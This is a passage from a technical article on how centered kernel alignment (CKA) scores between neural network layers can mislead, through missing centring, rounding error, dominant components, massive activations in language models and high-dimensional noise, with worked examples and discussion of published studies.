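where $\bar X$ is the centred representation. If the cloud shrinks tenfold and *E* stays the same size, the bound grows a hundredfold. A disturbance that could lower CKA by at most 0.0001 can then lower it by about 0.01, and after another tenfold shrinkage the bound no longer constrains the score. With correct centring, then, a collapsing layer can drift away from a score of 1 even when it is compared with a slightly disturbed copy of itself.

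### What a program returns for a constant layer

A programmer can avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant $\eta$ to the denominator. The score is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon^4\,\langle AA^{\top},BB^{\top}\rangle_F}{\varepsilon^4\,\|AA^{\top}\|_F\,\|BB^{\top}\|_F+\eta},$$

which goes to 0 as the clouds shrink. Suppose both norms are 1 and $\eta$ is $10^{-8}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the program returns 99.99% of the true CKA, at 0.01 it returns half, and at 0.001 it returns only 0.01%. Even a layer compared with itself falls from 1 to almost 0. In a heatmap of all pairs of layers, the collapsed layer would look unlike every layer, including itself.

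Other programs may use the opposite convention. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, study how categories of images become indistinguishable as noise builds up. Their score for two categories is related to CKA and can be the cosine between the two covariance matrices. They set it to 1 whenever a measure of the size of the variation differs between the categories by less than a threshold. This suits their aim of finding when categories merge. The same rule would return 1 for two layers that have both collapsed, because both sizes are close to zero.

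An exactly constant layer can therefore score 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on the code. "Not a number" is the most accurate result, since a constant layer has no arrangement of inputs to compare.

### Missing centring

The most direct way to get a score near 1 from a collapsed layer is to leave out the centring. The raw Gram matrix is

$$XX^{\top}=\|m\|^2\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}+\varepsilon\left(\mathbf{1}(Am)^{\top}+(Am)\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)+\varepsilon^2AA^{\top}.$$

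The first term adds the same number to every entry and is the only term that does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The matrix $YY^{\top}$ has the same form, so both matrices approach a multiple of the matrix of ones, and the cosine between them approaches 1 whatever the shapes of *A* and *B*.

The terms of order $\varepsilon$ are perpendicular to the table of ones, because the columns of *A* and *B* sum to zero. A small perpendicular change to a vector lowers its cosine with the original only in proportion to the square of the change. Working this out gives

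$$\text{uncentred alignment}\approx 1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}\left\|\frac{Am}{\|m\|^2}-\frac{Bq}{\|q\|^2}\right\|^2 .$$

For example, take four inputs and one feature per layer, with *x* = (101, 99, 100, 100) and *y* = (100, 100, 101, 99). Only the first two inputs differ from 100 in the first layer, and only the last two do in the second. With a single feature, uncentred alignment is the squared cosine between the two columns. Their inner product is 40,000 and each has a squared length of 40,002, so the alignment is (40,000/40,002)², or about 0.9999. After centring, the columns are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Their inner product is 0, so CKA is also 0.

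Changing the offset from 100 to other values leaves CKA at 0 but changes the uncentred score a great deal:

| Offset added to both layers | Uncentred alignment | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0 |

Without centring, the score can also be too low. If only one layer has a large offset, its raw Gram matrix is nearly constant, and a constant matrix is perpendicular to any centred matrix. Comparing *x* with its own centred copy, (1, −1, 0, 0), gives an uncentred alignment of 0.00005, although CKA is 1. Centring only one of the two matrices does not solve the problem. Cortes and colleagues prove that it gives the correct numerator, but the other matrix's offset remains in the denominator and pushes the score towards 0.

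Cortes and colleagues wanted a score that would predict which kernel leads to accurate predictions. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and the inner product is the simplest one. They used a small example to show why the score needs centring. A fraction $\alpha$ of the points sit at (−1, 0) and have one label, and the rest sit at (1, 0) and have the other. The kernel is the inner product plus 1. A vertical line separates the two groups perfectly, and centred alignment between kernel and labels is 1 for any mix of the two. Uncentred alignment is $\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$, which is 0.71 for an even mix. It reaches 1 only when all the points are in one place and there are no longer two groups to separate.

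In their experiments on five datasets, the harm from leaving out centring varied. On the Splice dataset, the correlation between a kernel's alignment with the labels and its accuracy was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without. On the other four, leaving out centring lowered the correlation less, at worst from 0.96 to 0.86. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026), in *The Confidence Score*, give the same reason for centring, that a kernel with a larger mean can get a higher uncentred score without being better suited to the task.

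Published formulas make it easy to leave out centring by mistake. *POUR* (2025), on removing selected knowledge from a network, writes CKA in terms of $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ with no centring step beside the formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, define a centred matrix for their covariance measures but write CKA with the symbol for the uncentred one. Both formulas are correct if *X* already stands for centred activations, but a programmer who applies either to raw activations will compute uncentred alignment. Liu and colleagues list the centring convention among the choices that affect their results.

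Centring also explains why CKA usually gives different numbers from representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method that compares tables of dissimilarities between inputs. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that the two methods are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

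### Gaussian kernels of fixed width

CKA can use other measures of similarity in place of inner products. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Since the kernel depends only on differences between inputs, a common offset in the activations has no effect on it.

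Collapse creates a constant in another way. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between inputs *i* and *j* in the cloud *A*, their distance in the shrunken cloud is $\varepsilon d_{ij}$, and for a fixed width

$$k(x_i,x_j)= 1-\frac{\varepsilon^2d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}+O(\varepsilon^4).$$

When two layers collapse, every entry of their kernel matrices approaches 1, so their uncentred score approaches 1 too. To remove this constant, the program has to centre each kernel matrix by subtracting the mean of each row and column and adding back the overall mean. Centring the activations beforehand does not help, because the constant comes from the kernel.

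Centring cancels the ones and turns $-d_{ij}^2/2$ into the inner product of the centred vectors, so the matrix becomes $(\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2)AA^{\top}$ plus much smaller terms. The Gaussian score therefore approaches the linear CKA of the residual clouds. Alvarez proves this in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* for a fixed cloud and a growing width, which is the same limit because only the ratio of distance to width matters. The difference between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ².

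For the columns *x* and *y* above and a Gaussian kernel of width 10, all the kernel entries lie between 0.98 and 1. The uncentred alignment is about 0.99995, while the centred score is about 0.00001, close to the 0 that the linear kernel gives.

Researchers choose a Gaussian kernel to give small distances more weight than linear CKA does. A kernel of fixed width loses this advantage during collapse, because once all distances are small compared with the width, it gives the same answer as linear CKA. How soon this happens depends on the data's eccentricity, which Alvarez (2026) defines in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* as the largest distance between inputs divided by the median distance. Data with outliers have high eccentricity and may need a larger width before the two kernels agree. Alvarez finds the same pattern in the geometry behind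 the score, where a Gaussian kernel with a large width represents the data as little more than a rescaled copy of the original.

Kornblith and colleagues set the Gaussian kernel's width σ to a fraction of the median distance between activations. If the activations shrink uniformly, σ shrinks in proportion and the kernel matrix stays the same. *REEF* (2024), which uses CKA to trace the origin of language models, includes a proof that the Gaussian score with such a width does not depend on scale. In exact arithmetic, this score stays sensitive to small distances throughout a uniform collapse.

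### Rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can distort a small cloud of activations far from the origin before anyone computes a score. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If a feature has a mean of 100 and varies by less than 0.25 either way, every value rounds to 100 and the feature becomes constant.

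Slightly more variation can be worse, because rounding then leaves a pattern that looks like data. Consider three layers with one feature each:

| Layer | Activations for four inputs | After rounding to bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 100.3, 100.2, 100.0, 99.9 | 100.5, 100, 100, 100 |
| *y* | 100.3, 99.9, 100.2, 100.0 | 100.5, 100, 100, 100 |
| *z* | 100.2, 100.3, 100.0, 99.9 | 100, 100.5, 100, 100 |

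Rounding error can raise or lower CKA. Rounding raises the CKA of *x* and *y* from 0.09 to exactly 1, because the same input happens to cross the rounding threshold in both layers. For *x* and *z*, which are much more alike, CKA falls from 0.81 to 0.11.

Only features whose mean is large compared with their spread have this problem. Near 0.1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a feature centred there can keep much smaller differences than a feature with a large mean. The damage to a layer's CKA score depends on how much of the remaining variance lies in features with large means.

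Usama and Chang ran all 17 of their language models in bfloat16, then computed CKA in 32-bit precision. The 32-bit calculation adds little error, but it cannot restore digits already lost in bfloat16. To check whether rounding affects a collapsed layer, a researcher can rerun the network at higher precision on some of the same inputs and compare the activations.

Calculating CKA can also destroy information that the stored activations still contain. Subtracting the feature means before forming the Gram matrix is mathematically equivalent to forming the raw Gram matrix and then centring it, but the second order is much riskier on a computer. For example, single precision stores the column (10,001, 9,999, 10,000, 10,000) exactly, and centring it first gives (1, −1, 0, 0) with no error.

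The raw Gram matrix, however, has entries near 100 million, where single-precision numbers are 8 apart. The square of 10,001 is 100,020,001, which rounds to 100,020,000. The product of 10,001 and 9,999 is 99,999,999, which rounds to 100,000,000. Both roundings remove the 1 that carries the information about the cloud's shape. Every entry is then a constant plus one number for its row and one for its column. Centring removes all three, so even if it adds no error of its own, it leaves a matrix of zeros, and CKA is 0/0.

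Wide layers reach such large numbers with smaller activations. With 1,000 features that each have a mean of 100, the raw Gram entries are near 10 million, where adjacent single-precision numbers are 1 apart. If each feature varies by about 0.01, the centred entries are only about 0.1, which is smaller than that spacing. Centring the features first would preserve these variations well, because single precision stores a value near 100 to within 0.000004.

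Numerical analysts call this loss catastrophic cancellation. Subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, makes this rarer but does not eliminate it. *Memory AMP* (2026), a paper on an algorithm for recovering signals, gives the example of subtracting 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ + 1. The answer should be 1, but in double precision it is 0 because the format cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly.

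*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes precautions against cancellation in a related calculation. The cosine was about 0.02, left over from a sum of terms of order 10¹⁰ that mostly cancelled. The researchers turned off reduced-precision matrix multiplication and summed the terms in double precision, because the rounding error would otherwise have been larger than the signal. For CKA, the corresponding precaution is to convert the activations to double precision and subtract each feature's mean before multiplying the matrices. Fixed-width Gaussian kernels also need double precision, because at a distance of 0.0001 widths the kernel value is about 0.999999995, which single precision rounds to exactly 1.

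### Word vectors that share one token

A collapse can also come from how researchers turn a network's activations into one vector per input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token. To get a single vector for a word or sentence, researchers often average its token vectors, which is called mean pooling.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the representations of word pairs by averaging activations over tokens. In models that read text from left to right, the averaged vectors of essentially any two words, even a random pair, had a cosine of about 1.000. This happened because a single token near the start of the text had an activation so large, and so little dependent on the content, that it dominated every average. For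 these models, Cárdenas Piepereit left the token at the first position out of the average.

The shared token acts like the common offset that raised the rectangle's cosines above 0.999, but centring fully removes its effect only if every input has the same number of tokens. Suppose the token's vector *g* has length 1,000 and is the same for every input. If every input has *T* tokens, the shared token adds *g*/*T* to each average, and centring removes it. If the token counts differ, it adds a vector of length 500 to the average for a two-token input and 333 for a three-token input. Centring leaves these differences in place, so the number of tokens becomes the largest source of variation. Two models that split text in similar ways could then get a high CKA for that reason alone. Leaving out the dominant token before averaging removes its effect whether or not the token counts differ.

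### An unnormalised distance

The division by zero at exact collapse comes from CKA's denominator, so a measure without one may look like an escape. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, analyse a measure of this type. Instead of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, centred kernel distance (CKD) measures how far apart they are. With $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the centred Gram matrices, each divided by its layer's number of features, the simplest estimate from *n* inputs is

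$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\|\bar K\|_F^2+\|\bar L\|_F^2-2\langle\bar K,\bar L\rangle_F\right).$$

A distance of 0 means that the two matrices are identical. CKD has a definite value even when a layer is exactly constant, but it is no better at separating similarity from collapse. If both clouds are scaled by $\varepsilon$, every term is multiplied by $\varepsilon^4$, so the distance approaches 0 as $\varepsilon$ does, whatever the shapes of the clouds. For the centred columns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), CKD is 0.71. It falls to 0.0071 when both shrink tenfold, and to 0.000071 when they shrink tenfold again. Someone who reads a small distance as similarity would conclude that the layers are converging, although their CKA is 0 throughout.

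CKD is more informative when only one layer collapses. It then approaches the size of the other layer's Gram matrix, divided by *n*, and stays above zero as long as that layer still varies. In the example, it settles at 0.5, below the original 0.71, so the collapse of one layer still brings the two closer together by this measure.

Xiong and colleagues chose CKD because its statistical error is easier to analyse when researchers can sample only some of the inputs and neurons. They show that CKD² has an unbiased estimator, one that is correct on average, and that CKA has none. They do not present CKD as a remedy for collapse or as a better score in general, and they acknowledge that its sensitivity to scale may be undesirable. A joint collapse drives CKD towards zero, where they warn that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, becomes unreliable. They suggest other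 methods, such as a permutation test, for deciding whether the distance is really zero.

Dividing by the sizes of the matrices would remove the dependence on scale, but it would also bring back the original problem. When the two centred matrices have the same norm,

$$\frac{n^2\,\mathrm{CKD}^2}{2\,\|\bar K\|_F^2}=1-\mathrm{CKA},$$

and at exact collapse the left side is again 0/0. Reporting the two norms next to the distance is more useful, because they show whether a small CKD comes from matching clouds or from clouds that have both nearly vanished.

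## When one direction or a few inputs carry the variance

CKA can be misleading when one direction accounts for most of a layer's variance, even if that variance is well above the noise floor. Correct centring and the absence of rounding error don't prevent this. CKA gives the most weight to large principal components, so a single very large one in each layer can almost entirely determine the score.

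### The first-component limit

In the eigenvalue form of CKA, $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the components and eigenvalues of *X*, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are those of *Y*. Write

$$a=\frac{\lambda_1}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad b=\frac{\mu_1}{\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

for the weight of the first component in each layer. The two first components contribute $ab\,\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2$ to the score. As their share of the variance tends to 1 in both layers, *a* and *b* tend to 1, all the other terms tend to 0, and

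$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\to\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2 .$$

The vector $u_1$ holds one number per input, the input's position along the layer's main direction. The limit is therefore the squared correlation between two columns of *n* numbers, one from each layer. Nothing else about the layers affects the score, even if they have thousands of features.

The first component dominates the score long before it carries all the variance. If it carries half the variance and 100 other components split the rest equally, it accounts for 99% of the score when the layer is compared with itself.

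A dominant direction in only one of the layers has a different effect. If *X* has one and *Y* does not, the score tends to

$$\frac{\sum_j\mu_j\,\langle u_1,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},$$

which cannot exceed *b*. For a layer *Y* with 100 equal components, *b* is 0.1. CKA then cannot rise above 0.1, even if the rest of *X* is a perfect copy of *Y*.

### One far input in a thousand

A single input can create a dominant direction. Even without one, two unrelated layers can have a CKA well above zero. For example, if each layer spreads 1,000 inputs equally over 100 directions, each has a participation ratio of 100, and their CKA is about 0.1. The principal components are vectors in a 999-dimensional space, so the squared overlap between two unrelated components averages 1/999. With equal eigenvalues, the CKA formula sums this overlap over all 100 × 100 pairs and divides by 100, which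 gives about 0.1.

Now suppose we move one input far away in both layers, each time along a direction that the other inputs do not use. We define a typical radius as the root-mean-square distance of the inputs from their mean. At 30 radii, the moved input adds about 30² = 900 to the summed squared distances, which were 1,000 before. It adds roughly 900² = 810,000 to the sum of squared entries in each Gram matrix, compared with 10,000 from the original cloud. Since this large contribution is almost the same in both matrices, the cosine between them is about 0.99.

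| Distance of the moved input, in radii | Top component's share of variance | Participation ratio | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| not moved | 1% | 100 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3% | 98 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 9% | 60 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 29% | 11 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 47% | 4.4 | 0.99 |

The other 999 inputs are as unrelated as before, and with 10 neighbours per input, neighbour stability stays near its chance level of 0.01. At 30 radii, the top component carries less than half of the variance, so checking whether its share is close to 100% would miss the problem. The participation ratio, however, falls from 100 to 4.4.

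The score depends on which input moves away from the others and in which direction. If the same input moves in each layer, along a direction in which the other inputs already vary, CKA is about 0.97, because the input's huge coordinate also multiplies the other inputs' coordinates along that direction. If a different input moves in each layer, CKA drops to about 0.003, well below the 0.1 for unrelated clouds.

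A larger test set reduces the influence of a single far input, but not of far inputs that make up a fixed proportion of the set. The eigenvalue grows with the number of far inputs times their squared distance, so ten inputs that move together by about three radii contribute as much as one input at ten radii.

### Block structure in image networks

Researchers saw the effect of a dominant component in image networks before they knew its cause. For *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the CKA heatmaps of the widest and deepest networks, a long run of layers formed a bright square because every layer in the run scored close to 1 with every other. The paper calls this pattern block structure. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on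 less data, so it depended on the size of the network relative to the amount of training data.

The first principal component explained most of the variance in the block's layers, but not in networks without a block. A heatmap of $\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2$ alone resembled the CKA heatmap, as expected from the limit. Removing the first component from every layer made the block almost disappear.

Layers outside the block were often similar across networks, but each network's block was unique, even when two networks differed only in their random starting weights. This was hard to explain, because hundreds of layers in one network preserved a component that had no counterpart in another.

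Nguyen and colleagues (2022) examined which images produced the component. In a 164-layer network, most test images had small projections onto it, but a small group had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design but different starting weights. The same images dominated throughout a block, which explains the high scores inside it. Scores between blocks in different networks were low because different images dominated in each network, as in the example above where a different input moves in each layer.

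The researchers then recomputed CKA without the dominant images. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three networks they examined, and in one of them removing the top 1% was enough. CKA with Gaussian or cosine kernels produced weaker blocks than linear CKA, but these also disappeared without the dominant images.

Two further experiments confirmed the role of colour. In one, the researchers filled each image with the colour of its top left pixel. Solid blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the blue photographs did, while solid white images produced much smaller activations. The second network showed the opposite pattern. In the other experiment, randomly changing the colours of the training images weakened the block.

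Nguyen and colleagues argue that the block reflects a real statistic of the dataset, since many photographs share a background colour, and that the layers do pass this component on. If so, CKA correctly describes what dominates the geometry. This is a fair defence of the score, but it does not show that the layers treat all images alike, since the block vanished for the remaining 90%. The researchers also eliminated the block by penalising the first component during training. This did not harm accuracy on new images, so the networks did not need such a dominant component to classify well.

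The layers in a block were still partly redundant. In the 2020 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues deleted parts of the networks one by one, and accuracy barely changed while they were deleting inside the block. High CKA and redundancy occurred together in these networks, but only the deletions established the redundancy.

### An outlier in only one layer

If an input lies far out in only one of two layers, CKA can be far too low. Davari and colleagues proved a general version of this. Take a centred representation *X* and choose a set *S* that contains a fraction $\rho$ of its inputs. Make a copy of *X* and move every input outside *S* by a distance *c* in one fixed direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between *X* and the copy tends to

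$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)},$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the inputs in *S* and PR is the participation ratio. Davari and colleagues call the change a subset translation.

The formula is a special case of the one-sided limit above. After a very large move, the copy's first component shows only which inputs moved. CKA then measures how strongly the original layer separates those inputs from the rest.

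For a single outlier, *S* contains one input. Moving all the other inputs away from the outlier is equivalent to moving the outlier away from them, because centring removes any shift that all inputs share. In the example with 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, an input at a typical distance from the mean gives 1/999 × 1 × 10, or about 0.01. Two layers that agree exactly on 999 inputs can therefore score almost zero. Moving the outlier 30 radii in only one layer already lowers the score to 0.12, whereas moving it that far in both layers raised the score for unrelated clouds to 0.99.

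The middle factor is a ratio of squared lengths, so shrinking all the activations does not change it. That is a problem for Davari and colleagues' suggestion that the factor is usually small because weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. The factor is large when the input is already an outlier in *X*. If the input starts 30 radii out, the formula gives a limit of about 0.99, so CKA stays high however much farther the input moves in the copy.

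The translation may not affect what the network does. The next layer's output stays the same if its weights are orthogonal to the direction of the translation. Davari and colleagues also consider a set *S* that a flat boundary separates from the other inputs. Some directions of translation preserve the boundary and the margins on both sides, so a linear classifier works equally well before and after, but CKA still falls to the limit.

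### Massive activations in language models

In language models, the far inputs are often individual tokens. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. At a few tokens, often including the first, some features of this vector take extremely large values, known as massive activations. Other tokens attend strongly to these tokens, regardless of what these tokens mean. If the rows of a representation are tokens, a token with massive activations acts like the far input in the example.

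Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance the first component accounts for in the middle layers of ten language models reading Wikipedia text. It was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, about 97% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and 70% to 78% in two Gemma-2 models. They were studying sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. The usual score for these has a weakness similar to CKA's. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

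The first component's dominance comes from training and is strongest in the middle of the network. In the small model Pythia-160M, this component carries 5% of the variance in the initial token vectors, 59% at layer 2 and about 93% in layers 3 to 5. Its share falls to 45% at layer 10 and to 6% after the final normalisation step. In three untrained copies of the model, it stays at about 4% to 5% throughout.

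Layers that share a dominant token will have high CKA. *OrthoRank* (2025) compared each token's vector across the layers of several Llama models. The first token's vector stayed almost the same even between distant layers, while the vectors of other tokens gradually changed. CKA between two layers will be high even if the dominant token points in a different direction in each, as long as it lies far from the other tokens in both layers.

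A natural remedy is to leave out the first token. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component's share without it, and the effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Share with all tokens | Share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a start token | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without a start token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
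| Gemma-2-2B, with a start token | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Llama's software normally puts a special start token before the text, and almost all of the dominance comes from that token. Without it, later tokens also have massive activations, and dropping the first token does little. In Qwen-2.5-7B, dropping the first token makes almost no difference.

Excluding tokens based on the length of their vectors worked better in a related model. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan excluded only the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. The first component's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

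Published figures for the same family of models may disagree because researchers include different tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that models with very large activations in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, need only one or two components there to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while others, including Llama-3-8B, need hundreds. The Llama-3-8B result would fit Delisle and Tan's 2.9% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B if the measured words rarely came first in their texts.

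The problem also occurs in image transformers. In DINOv2, which processes an image as a grid of patches, the first component carried 96.2% of the variance across patches. It carried only 4.0% in a version of the model with registers, which are extra tokens that let the model store intermediate results outside the patch tokens.

### Layer comparisons without the largest activations

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a related distortion in earlier language models, where a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between token vectors. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

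Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested CKA directly in *LastOPD*. They wanted to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the inner layers of the larger Qwen3-4B, and needed to know which layers corresponded. Before training, they computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, using the same tokens from 200 texts. CKA averaged 0.98 in the middle layers. On a mathematics test, the smaller model solved about 24% of the problems and the larger about 83%. Models of unequal ability can share some middle-layer features, so this gap alone does not show that the CKA scores are wrong.

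The similarity scores' lack of contrast between layers is stronger evidence against them. When Yang and colleagues matched each layer of the small model to its most similar layer in the large one, layers 1 to 15 all matched layer 6. They then removed the 1% of features with the largest average activations, 20 of 2,048 in the small model and 25 of 2,560 in the large one. This moved the best matches closer to pairs at the same relative depth. But layers 16 to 26 of the large model were still not the best match for any layer of the small one, and the CKA between the two models' last layers was only 0.38.

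When Yang and colleagues trained the small model to match the large one's layers, its final mathematics score was 11.3% with the removed features included in the training target and 5.6% without them. A few features can therefore distort a similarity score and still be useful to the model.

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that some early layers of LLaDA, a language model that generates text by a diffusion process, are almost identical by cosine similarity across ranges of more than 15 layers. Much of that similarity comes from a single feature, whereas setting the largest feature to zero in Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the similarities. But the paper also found that LLaDA tolerates heavy pruning of its early layers, so some of the apparent redundancy was real.

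Large activations may also explain surprisingly low scores. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 on 24 pairs of concepts, leaving out the first token for Qwen2. CKA was 0.81 to 0.82 when both models were untrained, but 0.013 to 0.015 after training. Neighbour overlap rose from at most 0.06 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few very large features in the trained models. The theorem on outliers in one layer makes this plausible, but repeating the comparison without those features would be a better test.

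CKA between language-model layers can be informative when the comparison leaves out the first token. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) used only the last token of each text and measured each layer's average CKA with its neighbours. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the first component hardly changed from layer to layer, while the top three components together changed at the same layers where CKA fell.

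These drops in CKA helped predict the effects of later fine-tuning. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned five chat and instruction models, then put the original weights back into a few layers at a time. The loss rose most where CKA had been lowest before fine-tuning, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97. For the LLaMA-2-7B base model, which had no chat training, the correlations were much weaker, between −0.31 and 0.15.

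### Pruning and merging similar layers

Several methods for shrinking language models rely on similarity between layers. In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found large blocks in the CKA heatmaps of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and took them as a sign that the middle layers are redundant and can be merged. They also protected the first two layers and the last one because of the heatmaps. But they decide whether to merge layers by using cosine similarity to compare the final activations of the original and merged models, so CKA only motivates the method. A pruning baseline in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) uses CKA more directly, treating a layer as redundant if its CKA score with the previous layer is high.

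Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed CKA between all layers of 13 language models. They report 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent as adjacent layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8. This is mostly because there are more non-adjacent pairs to count. A model with 36 layers has 35 adjacent pairs and 595 others. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, 32 of the 35 adjacent pairs reach 0.8 (91%), but only 114 of the 595 others do (19%). In SmolLM3-3B, which also has 36 layers, the figures are 100% and 93%. Such uniformly high scores could mean that the layers are redundant, but a shared dominant component would also produce them.

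Usama and Jung average each text's activations over all its tokens before computing CKA. If the texts are equally long, centring removes the effect of a single extreme first token. In models where other tokens also have massive activations, the averages may differ mainly in how many of these tokens each text contains. Delisle and Tan's percentages describe variation among single tokens, so they do not measure this effect in the averages. Repeating the calculation without the token vectors with the largest norms would measure it.

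The compressed models are better evidence of whether similar layers are interchangeable. Usama and Jung group similar layers, keep one from each group and briefly retrain the model. They group by cosine similarity, or by CKA if cosine similarity produces very uneven groups. Removing half the layers of Qwen2.5-7B did a lot of damage, raising its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 6.7 to 26.7. The grouping was still useful, since an established pruning method gave a perplexity of 44.9.

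The choice of which layer to keep in each group also mattered. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, with the same groups, keeping the layer most similar to the others gave a perplexity of 450, while keeping the layer that changed its input most gave 35. The choice would have made little difference if the layers in a group did the same job. Usama and Jung grouped this model's layers by cosine, so the result does not test CKA directly. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, grouping by CKA gave a perplexity of 48.9 and grouping by cosine gave 35.0.

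*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) describes models that answered science questions no better than chance after losing half their layers, even though their remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original models. The paper concludes that the pruned models largely kept the original features but could no longer use them to choose an answer. However, a dominant component that survived the pruning could produce the same scores, and CKA alone cannot show which explanation is right.

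## When only high-dimensional noise is left

CKA can also be close to 1 when no direction dominates. This can happen when the differences between activations for different inputs become smaller than random noise, and the noise varies in more dimensions than there are inputs. Two layers in this state get a high CKA even if their noise is independent.

For only noise to be left, the noise must not shrink along with the differences between inputs. Dropout and rounding can both produce such noise, because its size depends on the activations, including their mean, and not on how much they differ. If the activations cluster more tightly around a mean far from the origin, both kinds of noise stay about the same size.

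### Why independent noise looks alike

We model every activation as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, for *n* inputs and two layers with *p* and *q* features. A diagonal entry of the first layer's Gram matrix *K* is an input's squared length, a sum of *p* squares, so it is close to *p*. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of *p* products with random signs, so it averages 0 and has a typical size of $\sqrt p$. With 4,096 features, the diagonal entries are near 4,096 and the others are typically around 64 in magnitude.

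The matrix *K* is therefore close to *p* times the identity matrix, and the second Gram matrix *L* is close to *q* times the identity. After centring, both are close to multiples of

$$H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

and CKA is 1 for any two multiples of the same matrix. Geometrically, the inputs in each layer are all about equally far from one another. Any two layers with this arrangement match, whichever input is paired with which.

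The off-diagonal entries are small, but there are about $n^2$ of them. Their squares add about $n^2p$ to the squared norm of *K*, while the diagonal adds $np^2$. In the inner product of *K* and *L*, the off-diagonal products have random signs and largely cancel, which leaves about $npq$ from the diagonals. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{npq}{\sqrt{np(p+n)}\,\sqrt{nq(q+n)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{n}{q}\right)}},$$

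the formula that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give for large random matrices. For layers of equal width it becomes $p/(p+n)$. The size of the noise cancels out.

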